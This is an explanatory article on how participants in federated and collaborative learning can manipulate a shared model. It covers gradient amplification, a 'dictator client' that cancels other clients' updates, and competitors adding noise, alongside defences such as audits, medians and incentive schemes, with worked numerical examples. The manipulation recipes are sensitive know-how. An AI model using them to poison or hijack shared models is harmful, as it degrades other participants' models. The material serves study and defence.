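# Strategic manipulation of shared models in collaborative learning

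## Collaborative learning and the strategic contributor

In collaborative learning, several parties contribute to training one shared machine-learning model. The parties may be phones, hospitals, firms or people who label examples, and they take part because a model trained on everyone's data is usually better than one trained on any single party's. Medical records are a typical case. Boutros (2026) observes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

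When parties want different things from the shared model, one of them may send false information to get a model it prefers, reduce its own expenses, or leave a rival worse off, even if it has no wish to ruin the training. Almost all training methods assume that participants compute their contributions honestly, as Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*.

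An agent is any party that takes part in the training. Its report is whatever it sends, which can be a data point, a label, a preference, or numbers computed from data it keeps private.

### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the best-known form of collaborative learning, the data stay with their owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it at Google for mobile phones, which hold text and photographs that would make excellent training data but that few owners would want to upload. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on its phone keyboard, and Apple and Meta have built their own production systems, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). It appeals to regulators for much the same reason as it does to phone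 owners. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection authority, presents it as a way to reduce privacy risks because raw data remain at their source.

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers (its parameters), and its loss on some data measures how badly it predicts them. A round begins when a central server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to a selection of agents, here called clients. Client $k$ runs the model on its own $n_k$ examples and computes a gradient $g_k$, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise its loss. Only the gradient goes back. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and takes a small step the opposite way:

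$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The server sends out the new parameters and the next round begins. This version is called FedSGD. In a popular variant, federated averaging, each client takes several steps on its own data before reporting back, and the server averages the resulting parameters. The formula that combines the clients' reports into one model is called the aggregation rule, and in both versions it is a weighted mean.

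Suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, currently 4, and three clients with equal amounts of data have the losses $(w-1)^2$, $(w-2)^2$ and $(w-6)^2$. Their gradients are 6, 4 and −4, which average 2. At a learning rate of ¼, the parameter moves to 3.5, closer to 3, the value with the lowest average loss. If the third client falsely reports −16 instead of −4, the average becomes −2 and the parameter moves to 4.5, closer to the 6 that minimizes that client's own loss.

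### Why a false report is hard to detect

The server in this example holds three numbers. An honest client whose data favored the value 12 would also have sent −16, and the server could rule that out only by looking at the data, which the design prevents. Many systems hide even the individual reports by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined updates of many clients. In such a system, the server would never see the −16. Daly and colleagues, who have experience running such systems, concede that "even verification of client-side work can be difficult."

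Part of this problem looks solvable. In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) have each client make a binding commitment to its data and gradient before it learns whether it will be audited. A committee then repeats a random sample of the computations under encryption and accepts a gradient if it matches to within a small numerical tolerance. In tests where every gradient was audited, the committee rejected all the manipulated gradients and accepted all the others. But the audit checks only that the gradient follows from the data the client committed to, so a client that invents its data and computes the gradient from them correctly will pass.

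That leaves the data, where the obstacle is heterogeneity. The agents' data distributions differ, and so do the models that suit them best. The data on a phone reflect its user's habits, so McMahan and colleagues treated it as a defining property of the setting that no client's data represent the whole population. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) concluded in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the server cannot tell whether an update that looks nothing like the rest is an attack, which it should ignore, or comes from rare and valuable data, which it should keep.

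They proved this as a theorem. Let a share $\delta$ of the clients be dishonest, and let the honest clients' gradients differ from their own average by up to $\zeta^2$ in mean square. Then for any training algorithm, there are problems on which its error stays at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, however long it runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) contains a similar result. The idea behind its proof is to construct two training problems that have different best models but leave the server with the same aggregate. The server must then give the same answer to both problems, so it is wrong on at least one.

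Discarding unusual contributions does not solve this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognize handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, the data was spread unevenly across the clients, and no client cheated. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Taking the median of each gradient coordinate, a standard defense against outliers, reached 80.36%, because the model learned the common digits and largely ignored the rest.

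An important exception is a model flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink toward zero as training goes on, so a client that keeps sending large ones stands out. In that situation, though, the honest clients would have little reason to disagree about the model.

### The game and its vocabulary

Game theory offers a way to ask what an agent will send when nobody can check it. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, set the problem up as follows. Each of $N$ agents has its own data distribution $D_i$ and its own loss $F_i(w)$, the expected loss of the model on data from $D_i$. The server wants to minimize the average of these losses. Agent $i$ computes its true gradient $g_i$ but may send a different message

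$$m_i = a_i g_i + b_i \xi_i,$$

where $a_i$ is a scaling factor, $\xi_i$ is random noise and $b_i$ sets how much of it there is. Honesty means $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$. The agent's utility is $R_i(w) - p_i$, the reward it draws from the final model less any payment it has to make. In ordinary federated learning there are no payments, so $p_i = 0$.

Three terms describe how such a game can turn out, and a classroom thermostat illustrates them. Anna wants 18 degrees, Ben 20 and Carla 25. Each reports a temperature between 10 and 30, and each is unhappier the further the room is from his or her ideal. If the thermostat takes the mean of the reports and all three are honest, the room is at 21. Carla can do better by reporting 30, which raises it to 22.7. Anna responds by reporting 10. With Anna at 10, Ben at 20 and Carla at 30, the room is at 20. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, a set of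 strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Carla is now five degrees from her ideal, whereas she would be four away if everyone were honest. But if she alone went back to 25, the room would drop to 18.3, which is even further from her ideal.

Let the thermostat take the median instead. Honest reports give 20. Carla can report 30 and nothing happens. She can move the median only by reporting something below 20, and that makes the room colder. Anna is in the mirror-image position, and Ben already has what he wants. A rule with this property is strategyproof, meaning that honesty is best for each agent whatever the others report. Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s true ideal, $x_{-i}$ for the others' reports, $f$ for the rule and $c_i$ for the agent's loss. The condition is

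$$c_i\big(f(x_i, x_{-i})\big) \le c_i\big(f(x_i', x_{-i})\big)$$

for every false report $x_i'$ and every $x_{-i}$.

A strategyproof rule can leave the worst-off person further from their ideal than necessary. The midpoint between the two extreme ideals, 21.5 degrees, leaves nobody more than 3.5 degrees away, which is the best possible for whoever is worst off. But if the midpoint were the rule, Anna could report 11 and get exactly 18. The median prevents this but leaves Carla five degrees from her ideal. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of rules for choosing a point when people disagree about where it should be, reports that the median can leave the worst-off agent up to twice as far away as the best choice would, and that no strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee a lower ratio.

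As used here, "incentive compatible" is a weaker term, meaning that honesty is best, or nearly best, when the others are honest. (Economists often use it more broadly, with strategyproofness as its strongest form.) Suppose the three now read the same accurate thermometer, and each pays a fine equal to the gap between his or her reading and the average of the other two. If the others are honest, anyone who lies pays a fine that honesty would have avoided. If the others both add five degrees, the third pays least by adding five as well. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is the shared lie, and the scheme is not strategyproof. Chakarov and colleagues use an approximate version, in which lying can raise an agent's expected utility by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ when the others are honest.

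### Three ways in which objectives differ

None of this would matter if all agents and the server had the same objective. In practice, their objectives differ in at least three ways, and how they differ affects what kind of false report is worth sending.

The most obvious reason to manipulate is that agents want different models. The third client in the one-parameter example wanted 6 because its data favored it, not because it wished to harm the other two. Its natural move is to amplify, that is, to send a multiple of its true gradient. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) points out that an amplification factor of one is ordinary federated learning, and that as the factor grows without limit, the shared model approaches the one the agent would have trained alone. An agent free to choose the factor can therefore get either of these models or anything in between, so it has more to gain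 from tampering than from leaving. Clients with different data who train one model by averaging (the first case below) are in this position, as are the store managers whose labels feed a regression and the labelers who disagree about how an AI model should behave.

Agents may also agree on which model is best and still gain when the others' models are bad. Two firms that sell to the same customers would each like an accurate forecast of demand, and would like the other not to have one. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, in which competing firms estimate the same quantity. Amplification does not obviously help such firms, but noise does, because a firm can add noise to what it sends and keep a model without the added noise for itself.

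Cost is another source of conflict. Collecting data takes money and computing a gradient takes electricity, so an agent that wants the same good model as everyone else may still prefer that somebody else pay for it. Su and colleagues describe "economically motivated" clients who skip the computation, resend an old gradient or make one up. Disclosure can also be a burden, so an agent that adds noise to protect its privacy probably belongs in this category, even though its report looks just like a competitor's. This conflict is discussed further in the case of data owners who bear different costs.

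### Strategic and adversarial agents

All the agents described so far are strategic, meaning that they misreport only when, and only as far as, it serves their own objective. Research on the security of federated learning has instead mostly studied adversarial or Byzantine agents, which may send anything, including whatever harms the model most. In the model of Karimireddy and colleagues, these agents can also collude and may know everything about the other clients. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers garbled messages and software errors as well as hackers, as the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* explains. Researchers who call an agent Byzantine are therefore making a cautious assumption about what the server might receive, whatever the agent's motives.

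The distinction between Byzantine and strategic agents changes what a designer tries to do. A Byzantine agent may do anything, so the designer can't rely on incentives to influence it. Instead, the designer assumes a limit on the share of such agents, always below one half in the analysis of Karimireddy and colleagues, and asks how much damage the training can survive. A strategic agent has an objective, and a designer who knows roughly what it is can try to make honesty the agent's best choice. Dorner and colleagues draw much the same contrast, saying that they want to prevent manipulation altogether, while researchers studying Byzantine agents aim to withstand it. A rule that makes honesty the best choice has one advantage over a robustness guarantee, which is that it can work even when every agent is strategic, as the median thermostat does. However, it is more fragile because it depends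 on the designer having described the agents' objectives correctly, and the median thermostat would not stop a fourth person from lying if that person wanted the other three to be cold.

Such people do exist, and the distinction between the two types is not always clear. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) recounts work on spiteful bidders in auctions, who draw utility from other people's losses. A competing firm that cared very little about its own model would behave much like one of these bidders. The same paper describes protocols for mixed populations, which tolerate a fixed share of Byzantine participants and give the self-interested remainder sufficient reason to follow the rules.

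"Strategic" has another established meaning in machine learning. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research on people who alter their own features to get a better decision from a model, for instance by opening extra credit accounts before they apply for a loan. Strategic agents in collaborative learning try to influence the model itself.

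### External intervention

To make honesty worthwhile, a designer can look for an aggregation rule under which no one gains by lying, as with the median in the classroom. Otherwise the designer needs an external intervention, meaning payments, penalties, verification or contracts added to the aggregation rule to change how much participants gain by misreporting. The fine on thermometer readings was one example. The audits of Su and colleagues are another, since each client locks up a deposit before training and loses the deposit if it fails an audit.

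An intervention can respond only to what someone can observe, which in federated learning excludes the data. Audits partly get around this by checking the computation. The payment rules of Dorner and colleagues use only the agents' observable behavior, so any penalty for dishonesty must be based on their reports.

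## Clients with different data who train one model by averaging

An agent that cares only about its own accuracy can still have reason to lie. Suppose the shared model is a single number, and the values that best fit the data of three agents, A, B and C, are 0, 2 and 10. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between the model and its own best value, and the aggregation rule is the mean.

If all three are honest, the model is 4, which gives the lowest total loss, 56 (16 for A, 4 for B and 36 for C). But C can report 28 instead of 10. The mean of 0, 2 and 28 is 10, so C gets the model it wanted, while A's loss rises to 100 and B's to 64.

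A can likewise answer C's 28 with −30, which brings the model to 0, and C can then answer with 58. As long as the server accepts any number, the game has no equilibrium, because whichever client reports last can move the model to the value it wants.

Now let the server accept only reports between 0 and 10. C can no longer exaggerate, since its ideal is already at the upper limit, and A is stuck at the lower one. B still has room. It wants 2, the honest mean is 4, and so it reports 0. The reports are then 0, 0 and 10 and the model is 3.33. A and B would both like it lower and C would like it higher, but none of them can move it in that direction, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The total loss is 57.33, about 2% more than under honesty. C, who stood to gain most when it could report anything, ends up telling the truth and paying for B's lie, with a loss of 44.4 instead of 36. (The median would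 give 2 and leave none of them a reason to lie.)

### Average voting

Economists worked out the general version of this game as a question about voting. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, considered $n$ voters who each name a number between 0 and 1, with a weighted average of the votes as the outcome. They point out that some tax systems work this way. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, for instance, households could choose whether their property tax went to the public school board or to a separate one, so each board's share was an average of the households' choices, weighted by the tax they paid.

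They proved that the game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria have the same outcome. In equilibrium, anyone who wants a higher outcome must be voting 1, because otherwise they could raise their vote and bring the outcome closer to their ideal. Likewise, anyone who wants a lower outcome must be voting 0. Only a voter who wants exactly the current outcome can be voting anything in between. Suppose two equilibria had different outcomes. Everyone who votes above 0 in the higher equilibrium wants at least that outcome, which is more than the lower one, so they must all vote 1 in the lower equilibrium. The average vote in the lower equilibrium would then be at least as high as in the higher one, which is a contradiction.

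With equal weights, the outcome is

$$y^* = \mathrm{median}\left(b_1, \dots, b_n, \tfrac{1}{n}, \tfrac{2}{n}, \dots, \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right),$$

where $b_i$ is voter $i$'s ideal. The fixed numbers are the averages that result when exactly one voter, two voters and so on vote 1 and the rest vote 0. For A, B and C, on a scale from 0 to 10, the list is 0, 2, 10, 3.33 and 6.67, and its median is 3.33. The same formula explains why the classroom thermostat ended up at Ben's 20 degrees when it used the mean. The three ideals were 18, 20 and 25, and limits of 10 and 30 put the fixed numbers at 16.7 and 23.3.

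The formula also implies that the limits on reports can greatly affect the model. If the server accepts reports from 0 to 20, C reports 20 and the model is 6.67. If it accepts −10 to 20, the model is 2. The agents' ideals and the honest mean of 4 are the same in every case. A limit that an engineer might set only to keep out garbage can therefore determine whose model everyone gets.

Renault and Trannoy worried less about manipulation than about majority voting, which selects the median ideal and can ignore a minority completely. Under average voting with equal weights, the equilibrium is never further from the midpoint of the scale than the median is, so a sizeable minority at one end usually gets some of what it wants. Averaging likewise gives a client with rare data some influence, even when every client exaggerates.

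*The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) showed that with $n$ agents, the total squared error in equilibrium can be $n$ times what it would be under honest reporting, and is never more than $2n$ times as large. Ten agents who may report anything from 0 to 10 are enough to reproduce the paper's worst case. Nine want the mean to be 10 and one wants it to be 9. If all ten report honestly, the mean is 9.9 and the total squared error is 0.9. If the agent who wants 9 reports 0 instead, the mean drops to 9 and the error rises to 9, even if the other nine always tell the truth. The ratio is so large mainly because the agents almost agree, which makes the honest error tiny. In the example with A, B and C, who disagree a lot, the ratio is only 1.02.

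Hossain and Shah also note that a strategyproof rule would produce the same outcome as the equilibrium. If the server asked the agents for their ideals and applied the median formula itself, no agent would gain by lying. The result would be no better for the group than the manipulated mean, but the server would learn the agents' true ideals.

### Why a small exaggeration pays

Most models have many parameters, and most clients send gradients rather than ideals, but clients still have an incentive to exaggerate. Let $f_i$ be client $i$'s loss, and let $w^*$ be the model that minimizes the summed loss $G = \sum_j f_j$. At $w^*$ the clients' gradients add up to zero, but the individual gradients need not be zero. When the model shared by A, B and C is at 4, their gradients are 8, 4 and −12. Each client would still like to move the model, which stays at 4 only because the gradients cancel.

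Suppose agent $i$ multiplies every gradient it sends by $1+\varepsilon$. Training then settles where $\nabla G(w) + \varepsilon \nabla f_i(w) = 0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the direction in which the model moves:

$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -(\nabla^2 G)^{-1} \nabla f_i$$

Here $\nabla^2 G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $G$, which describes how sharply the summed loss curves upward around its minimum. The agent's own loss therefore changes at the rate

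$$\frac{df_i}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f_i^{\top} (\nabla^2 G)^{-1} \nabla f_i.$$

If $G$ curves upward in every direction, this rate is a negative number $-q_i$ whenever $\nabla f_i$ is not zero. A small exaggeration reduces the agent's loss by about $\varepsilon q_i$. The summed loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises by only about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 q_i$.

For C, $q_i$ is $144/6 = 24$. If C exaggerates by 10%, the formulas give a gain of 2.4 for C and a loss of 0.12 for the group. The exact figures are 2.29 and 0.11, and the model moves from 4 to 4.19. A and B together lose 2.40, so a small exaggeration is almost entirely a transfer from the other agents to the one who lies. A server that monitored only the average loss would hardly detect the lie. A fine proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ could shrink the lie but not eliminate it, because for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the gain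 is always larger than the fine.

The argument fails if the agent's gradient at $w^*$ is zero, which happens when all agents have the same best model or when the model is flexible enough to fit everyone's data at once. It also fails if the aggregation rule does not respond to small changes, as with the median.

The calculation also makes assumptions that real training often violates. It assumes that the losses are smooth and that training reaches an isolated minimum, but a neural network has many minima and may stop well short of any of them. For such models, the argument gives a reason to expect manipulation but doesn't prove that it benefits the client. (In the neural-network experiments of Chakarov and colleagues, amplified gradients did generally help the client who sent them.) The calculation also assumes that the client knows its own loss, which in practice it can only estimate from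 a sample of data.

### How much amplification gains

Larger exaggerations also pay, and they can have odd side effects. Chakarov and colleagues give an example with four clients and a model with one parameter $x$. Client 1 triples its gradients, which moves the optimum from 5/4 to 15/16. The losses change as follows:

| Client | Loss function | All honest, $x = 1.25$ | Client 1 triples, $x = 0.9375$ |
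|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^2$ | 1.563 | 0.879 |
| 2 | $(x-1)^2 + 1$ | 1.063 | 1.004 |
| 3 | $3(x-2)^2 + 2$ | 3.688 | 5.387 |
| 4 | $(x-0.5)^2 + 3$ | 3.563 | 3.191 |
| Sum | | 9.875 | 10.461 |

Clients 2 and 4 also gain from client 1's lie, because they too wanted a smaller $x$. Only client 3 is worse off. The server could not have caught client 1 by looking for steep gradients, since client 3's honest loss is just as steep as the one client 1 pretends to have. If client 3 retaliates by tripling its own gradients, the optimum moves to 1.39. Client 1 is then worse off than if both had been honest, with a loss of 1.94, and client 3 is better off, with a loss of 3.11.

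Chen and Wang derived a formula for what amplification is worth. In their setting there is no server. Each agent keeps its own copy of the model, repeatedly mixes it with its neighbors' copies, and takes a step along its own gradient. Their Lemma 1 concerns $N$ agents who estimate a mean together. Agent $i$'s data have mean $\mu_i$, the average of all these means is $\mu$, and the agent's loss is its expected squared distance from $\mu_i$. If agent $i$ multiplies its gradients by $a > 1$ in every round while the others are honest, then in the limit of long training its error shrinks by the factor

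$$\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2,$$

and the average error of all the agents rises by $\left(\frac{a-1}{a+N-1}\right)^2 \lVert \mu - \mu_i \rVert^2$. The reason is that the amplifying agent counts as $a$ agents. The group then behaves as if it had $a+N-1$ members, and the model settles at their mean.

With ten agents and $a = 3$, the agent's error falls to $(10/12)^2$, or 69.4%, of what it would be if the agent were honest. The average error rises by $(2/12)^2$, or 0.028, times the squared distance between $\mu$ and $\mu_i$. As multiples of that squared distance, the agent's own error falls by 0.306, and the other nine agents' errors rise by 0.583 in total, or about 0.065 each.

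The gain also depends heavily on the number of agents. With a thousand agents, one that triples its gradients cuts its error by only 0.4%. To halve the distance between the shared model and the one it prefers, an agent needs $a = N+1$, so in a group that large it would have to send updates about a thousand times their true size. Even a crude limit on the size of updates would prevent that, but such a limit would do little in a consortium of five hospitals.

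A client can also achieve more than any fixed multiple allows. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) describes a "dictator client", which needs to know only the server's learning rate. After each round, the client divides the model's change by the learning rate and subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the sum of the other clients' gradients. In the next round, it sends a gradient that cancels this sum and adds the step it would have taken if it were training alone. The other clients' influence therefore never lasts more than one round.

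In one experiment, five clients each held images of two handwritten digits. Under ordinary training, the shared model reached 66.8% accuracy on the data of the client with fours and fives. When that client became a dictator by subtracting the other clients' gradients, accuracy rose to 97.4% on its own data and was zero on everyone else's. When all five clients tried this at once, the loss grew on everyone's data. Each client's gradient was added once and subtracted by each of the other four clients, so the model moved in the wrong direction.

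Alipour and Amiri classify dictators as malicious. The label is fair in one respect, but dictators want a model that fits their own data.

A client that cared only about its own accuracy could have trained the same model on its own. Taking over the shared model makes sense mainly for a client that wants others to use its model, or that is rewarded for how much it seems to contribute, a motive that Alipour and Amiri mention.

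### Noisy data as a brake

A client that takes part to get a more accurate model benefits from other clients' data. The more it amplifies its own gradients, the more it relies on its own limited sample, and at some point this hurts accuracy more than it helps. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* illustrates the trade-off with a simulation of two agents who fit a line together, one with 50 examples and the other with 400. The smaller agent did best with an amplification factor only slightly above one when their data were nearly alike, but no factor was too large when their data were very different. Agents gain most from amplification when their data are unusual and they have enough of it to do without the others.

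Chakarov and colleagues give an exact condition for a simple case. Each of $N$ clients draws one sample, whose mean $\mu_i$ is the number it wants to estimate and whose variance is $\sigma^2$. The server returns the average of the reports. If the other clients are honest, the client with the largest mean, $\mu_1$, gains by multiplying its sample by some constant $c > 1$ provided that

$$\mu_1(\mu_1 - \mu) > \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

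The left side grows with the client's distance from the group, and the right side is the noise in an honest average. If C again has a true mean of 10, the group mean is 4, and the noise variance is 9, the condition holds easily, since 60 is more than 3. C's best factor is 2.57, which lowers its expected squared error from 39 to 9.2. Without noise the best factor would be 2.8, which gives the earlier report of 28. C can't calculate the factor exactly, because that would require knowing the mean it is trying to estimate, but any factor between 1 and about 4.1 gives a lower expected error than honesty. C would have no reason to exaggerate only if the noise variance reached 180, at which point the standard deviation would be greater than the distance between A and C.

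This model is artificial in one respect. The clients multiply their samples, so the effect of a given factor depends on where zero happens to be on the scale. Client A, whose mean is 0, cannot shift the expected result by scaling. Gradients don't have this problem, because a zero gradient always means that the client wants no change.

Chakarov and colleagues also ask what happens when every client scales. They let the clients' means vary around a common center with variance $s^2$, and let the center itself vary around zero with variance $m^2$. Each client's sample average has a noise variance of $u$. When this is the same for all, their equilibrium factor can be written as

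$$c = \frac{m^2 + s^2}{m^2 + (s^2 + u)/N}.$$

Clients exaggerate in equilibrium if $(N-1)s^2$ is greater than $u$, meaning that they differ enough relative to the noise in their data. If their data are too noisy, they shrink their reports to rely more on everyone else's. Chen and Wang exclude factors below one from their analysis, arguing that no rational agent would reduce its own influence. That is reasonable in their setting, where agents draw fresh data in every round and the noise eventually averages out, but it is not true in general.

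As the number of clients grows, the factor approaches $1 + s^2/m^2$ and each client's expected squared error approaches $s^2 + s^4/m^2$. Chakarov and colleagues conclude that this is worse than honesty when the clients differ a lot. But their formula for the honest error is missing a factor of $1/N$. With the correction, the honest error approaches $s^2$, so in a large group the equilibrium is worse than honesty no matter how much the clients differ. For instance, if $s^2$ is 1 and $m^2$ is 4, every client inflates its report by 25% and has an expected squared error 25% higher than if all had been honest. The clients here are alike before they learn their means, and they all lose on average, whereas two of the three came out ahead in the game between A, B and C.

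### Personalized models

If the trouble is that clients want different models, an obvious remedy is to give them different models. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, analyze a common way of doing this. Each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$, all the users share a model $\rho$, and training minimizes

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2,$$

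where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on user $n$'s data. The second term ties the personal models to the shared one. A very large $\lambda$ leads back to a single common model, while a user with a lot of data ends up mostly ignoring $\rho$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and honest reports, A, B and C share a model of 4 and have personal models of 2, 3 and 7. C's loss falls from 36 to 9, but C can still gain by lying. If the server computes the personal models from the reports, C can claim an ideal of 14.5 and get a personal model of exactly 10, its true ideal. The shared model rises to 5.5, and A and B end up with 2.75 and 3.75. Personalization reduces both the size of the lie and the damage to A and B.

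The motive to lie can disappear if clients personalize the model themselves. Suppose the server returns the mean of the reports and each client then builds its own model locally. C knows what it sent, so it can subtract its report from the total, recover the average of the other two, and combine that with its own data in whatever proportion it likes. It gets the same result whether it reported 10 or 28. C then has no reason either to lie or to be honest, so a slight concern about privacy or cost could decide which it does. Over many rounds of training, subtraction removes C's influence less completely, because the others compute their gradients on a model that C's earlier reports have already changed.

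None of this helps if a client cares about the shared model itself. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that this is common on social media, where users often have views about what a platform should recommend to other people. In content moderation, users disagree about which words are abusive, and removing a post for only some of them would hardly settle the disagreement. They show that when a squared penalty ties personal models to the shared one, a single strategic user can steer the shared model to any target. They also prove that, if the losses are convex and the learning method recovers a user's preferred model from enough honest data, a strategic user can get the same result without falsifying any gradients, by inventing a dataset and then following the protocol.

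Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance limits each user's pull on the shared model to $\lambda$, which prevents arbitrary manipulation but still allows some. Little work has examined how much this matters in practice. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) observes that standard personalization methods assume every client follows the protocol. Users with little data of their own, who depend on the shared model and have the most to gain from collaboration, are the most exposed.

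## Competing firms that estimate the same quantity

Clients who all want the same model have no reason to skew it toward their own needs. But if they are competitors, such as firms that forecast demand from the same customers, each may gain from the others' mistakes.

### A reward for other firms' errors

Dorner and colleagues model this situation as a game with one round. Each of $N$ firms has $n$ data points and is supposed to report their mean, $\bar{x}_i$. The server sends everyone the average of the reports, and each firm uses it to form a final estimate $\theta_i$ of the true value $\mu$. The firm's reward is

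$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert \theta_j - \mu \rVert^2 - \lambda_i \lVert \theta_i - \mu \rVert^2,$$

the average squared error of its rivals minus $\lambda_i$ times its own. If all firms have the same $\lambda$, their rewards add up to $(1-\lambda)$ times their total error. The game is therefore zero-sum at $\lambda = 1$, and above 1 the firms as a group do best when everyone is accurate.

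A firm can attack by sending $\bar{x}_i + \alpha_i \xi_i + b_i$ instead of $\bar{x}_i$. Here $\xi_i$ is random noise with mean zero and variance one, $\alpha_i$ sets its size, and $b_i$ is a bias. The firm knows what it added, so it can correct the result for its own use. For example, if the server averages ten reports and the firm adds 30 to its own, the average rises by 3, and the firm subtracts 3 from the number the server sends back.

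To defend itself against the others, the firm mixes this corrected average with its own data, giving its own data a weight of $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the expected squared error that results. It is easier to read with two abbreviations:

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\sigma_\star^2, \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{E}[\alpha_j^2]+\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert\sum_{j\ne i}b_j\Big\rVert^2\Big)$$

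Here $v$ is the error of a firm that uses only its own data. Its first part is ordinary sampling error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data within a firm. The second is heterogeneity, since the firms' own true means may scatter around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma_\star^2$. $M_i$ is the damage from the rivals' noise and bias, divided by $N^2$ because each report has a weight of $1/N$ and the errors are squared. The firm's error is then

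$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_i-\mu\rVert^2 = (1-\beta_i)^2\left(\frac{v}{N}+M_i\right)+\beta_i^2 v+2\beta_i(1-\beta_i)\frac{v}{N}.$$

The large bracket is the error of the corrected average, and the $\beta_i^2$ term comes from the firm's own data. The last term appears because both estimates use the firm's data, so their errors are correlated.

The firm's own $\alpha_i$ and $b_i$ do not appear anywhere in the formula, which means that lying costs it no accuracy at all.

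Take ten firms with 100 data points each, a variance of 100 and no heterogeneity. A firm that works alone has an expected squared error of 1, and honest pooling reduces this to 0.1. (If the firms' true means also varied, with a variance of 3, the figures would be 4 and 0.4. Heterogeneity makes collaboration more valuable here, because every firm wants the overall mean and not its own.) Now one rival adds noise:

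| Variance of the rival's noise | Error with full trust ($\beta = 0$) | Best $\beta$ | Error with best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 25 | 0.350 | 0.22 | 0.296 |
| 100 | 1.100 | 0.53 | 0.574 |
| 400 | 4.100 | 0.82 | 0.835 |
| 10,000 | 100.100 | 0.99 | 0.992 |

If one firm adds noise of variance 400 to what it shares, a competitor that trusts the average completely has four times the error it would have alone. The best defense lowers the competitor's error to 0.835, but that firm still loses most of the benefit of collaborating. The lying firm subtracts its own noise, so its error remains 0.1.

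According to the formula, a constant bias of 20 would do the same damage as this noise. But bias is less reliable, because rivals who guessed it could subtract it, and opposite biases from two firms would cancel out.

### Why there is no equilibrium

Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which all the manipulation is finite (their Corollary 4.2). Suppose there were one. Each firm would choose the weight that minimizes its own error, which is

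$$\beta_i^* = \frac{M_i}{\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)v+M_i}.$$

As long as $M_i$ is finite, $\beta_i^*$ is less than one, so the firm gives the shared average some weight. A rival can then increase the firm's error by adding more noise, and loses nothing by doing so, which means the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

One firm also cannot lie without limit while the rest stay honest, because it would still rely on the other nine, and they could gain by misleading it. In the limit, every firm uses only its own data, with an error of 1, and gains nothing from collaborating.

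None of this depends on $\lambda$. A firm that cared a thousand times more about its own accuracy than about its rivals' errors would still add noise, because the noise doesn't affect its own accuracy. With $\lambda = 2$, each of the ten firms gets a reward of −0.1 if everyone is honest and −1 if the collaboration collapses.

### What the result depends on

The result depends most on the assumption that lying doesn't increase a firm's own error. If a firm couldn't subtract its noise and everyone trusted the shared average, the noise would increase the firm's own error by as much as each rival's, and lying would benefit the firm only if $\lambda$ were less than 1. Training a neural network falls between these two cases, since a firm can fully subtract only the noise it added in the last round.

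Firms might also worry about getting caught. In the example, honest reports have a standard deviation of 1, so a server that could see individual reports could easily detect noise with a standard deviation of 20. Dorner and colleagues therefore consider a version in which firms can manipulate their reports only by adding noise with a standard deviation of at most $A$. This game does have an equilibrium, in which every firm adds as much noise as allowed. With $A = 3$, each firm gives its own data a weight of 0.47 and has an error of 0.53, which is five times the error under honest reporting but about half the error it would have using only its own data.

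Dorner and colleagues point out that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as more firms join, just as it does under honest pooling. But with the same limit, the constant is about ten times larger, so with a thousand firms the error is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 if everyone is honest.

Some noise is also very hard to distinguish from honest data. A firm that secretly leaves out 75 of its 100 data points at random sends a mean with a variance of 4 instead of 1, as if it had added noise of variance 3. If all ten firms did this, each would have an error of 0.31.

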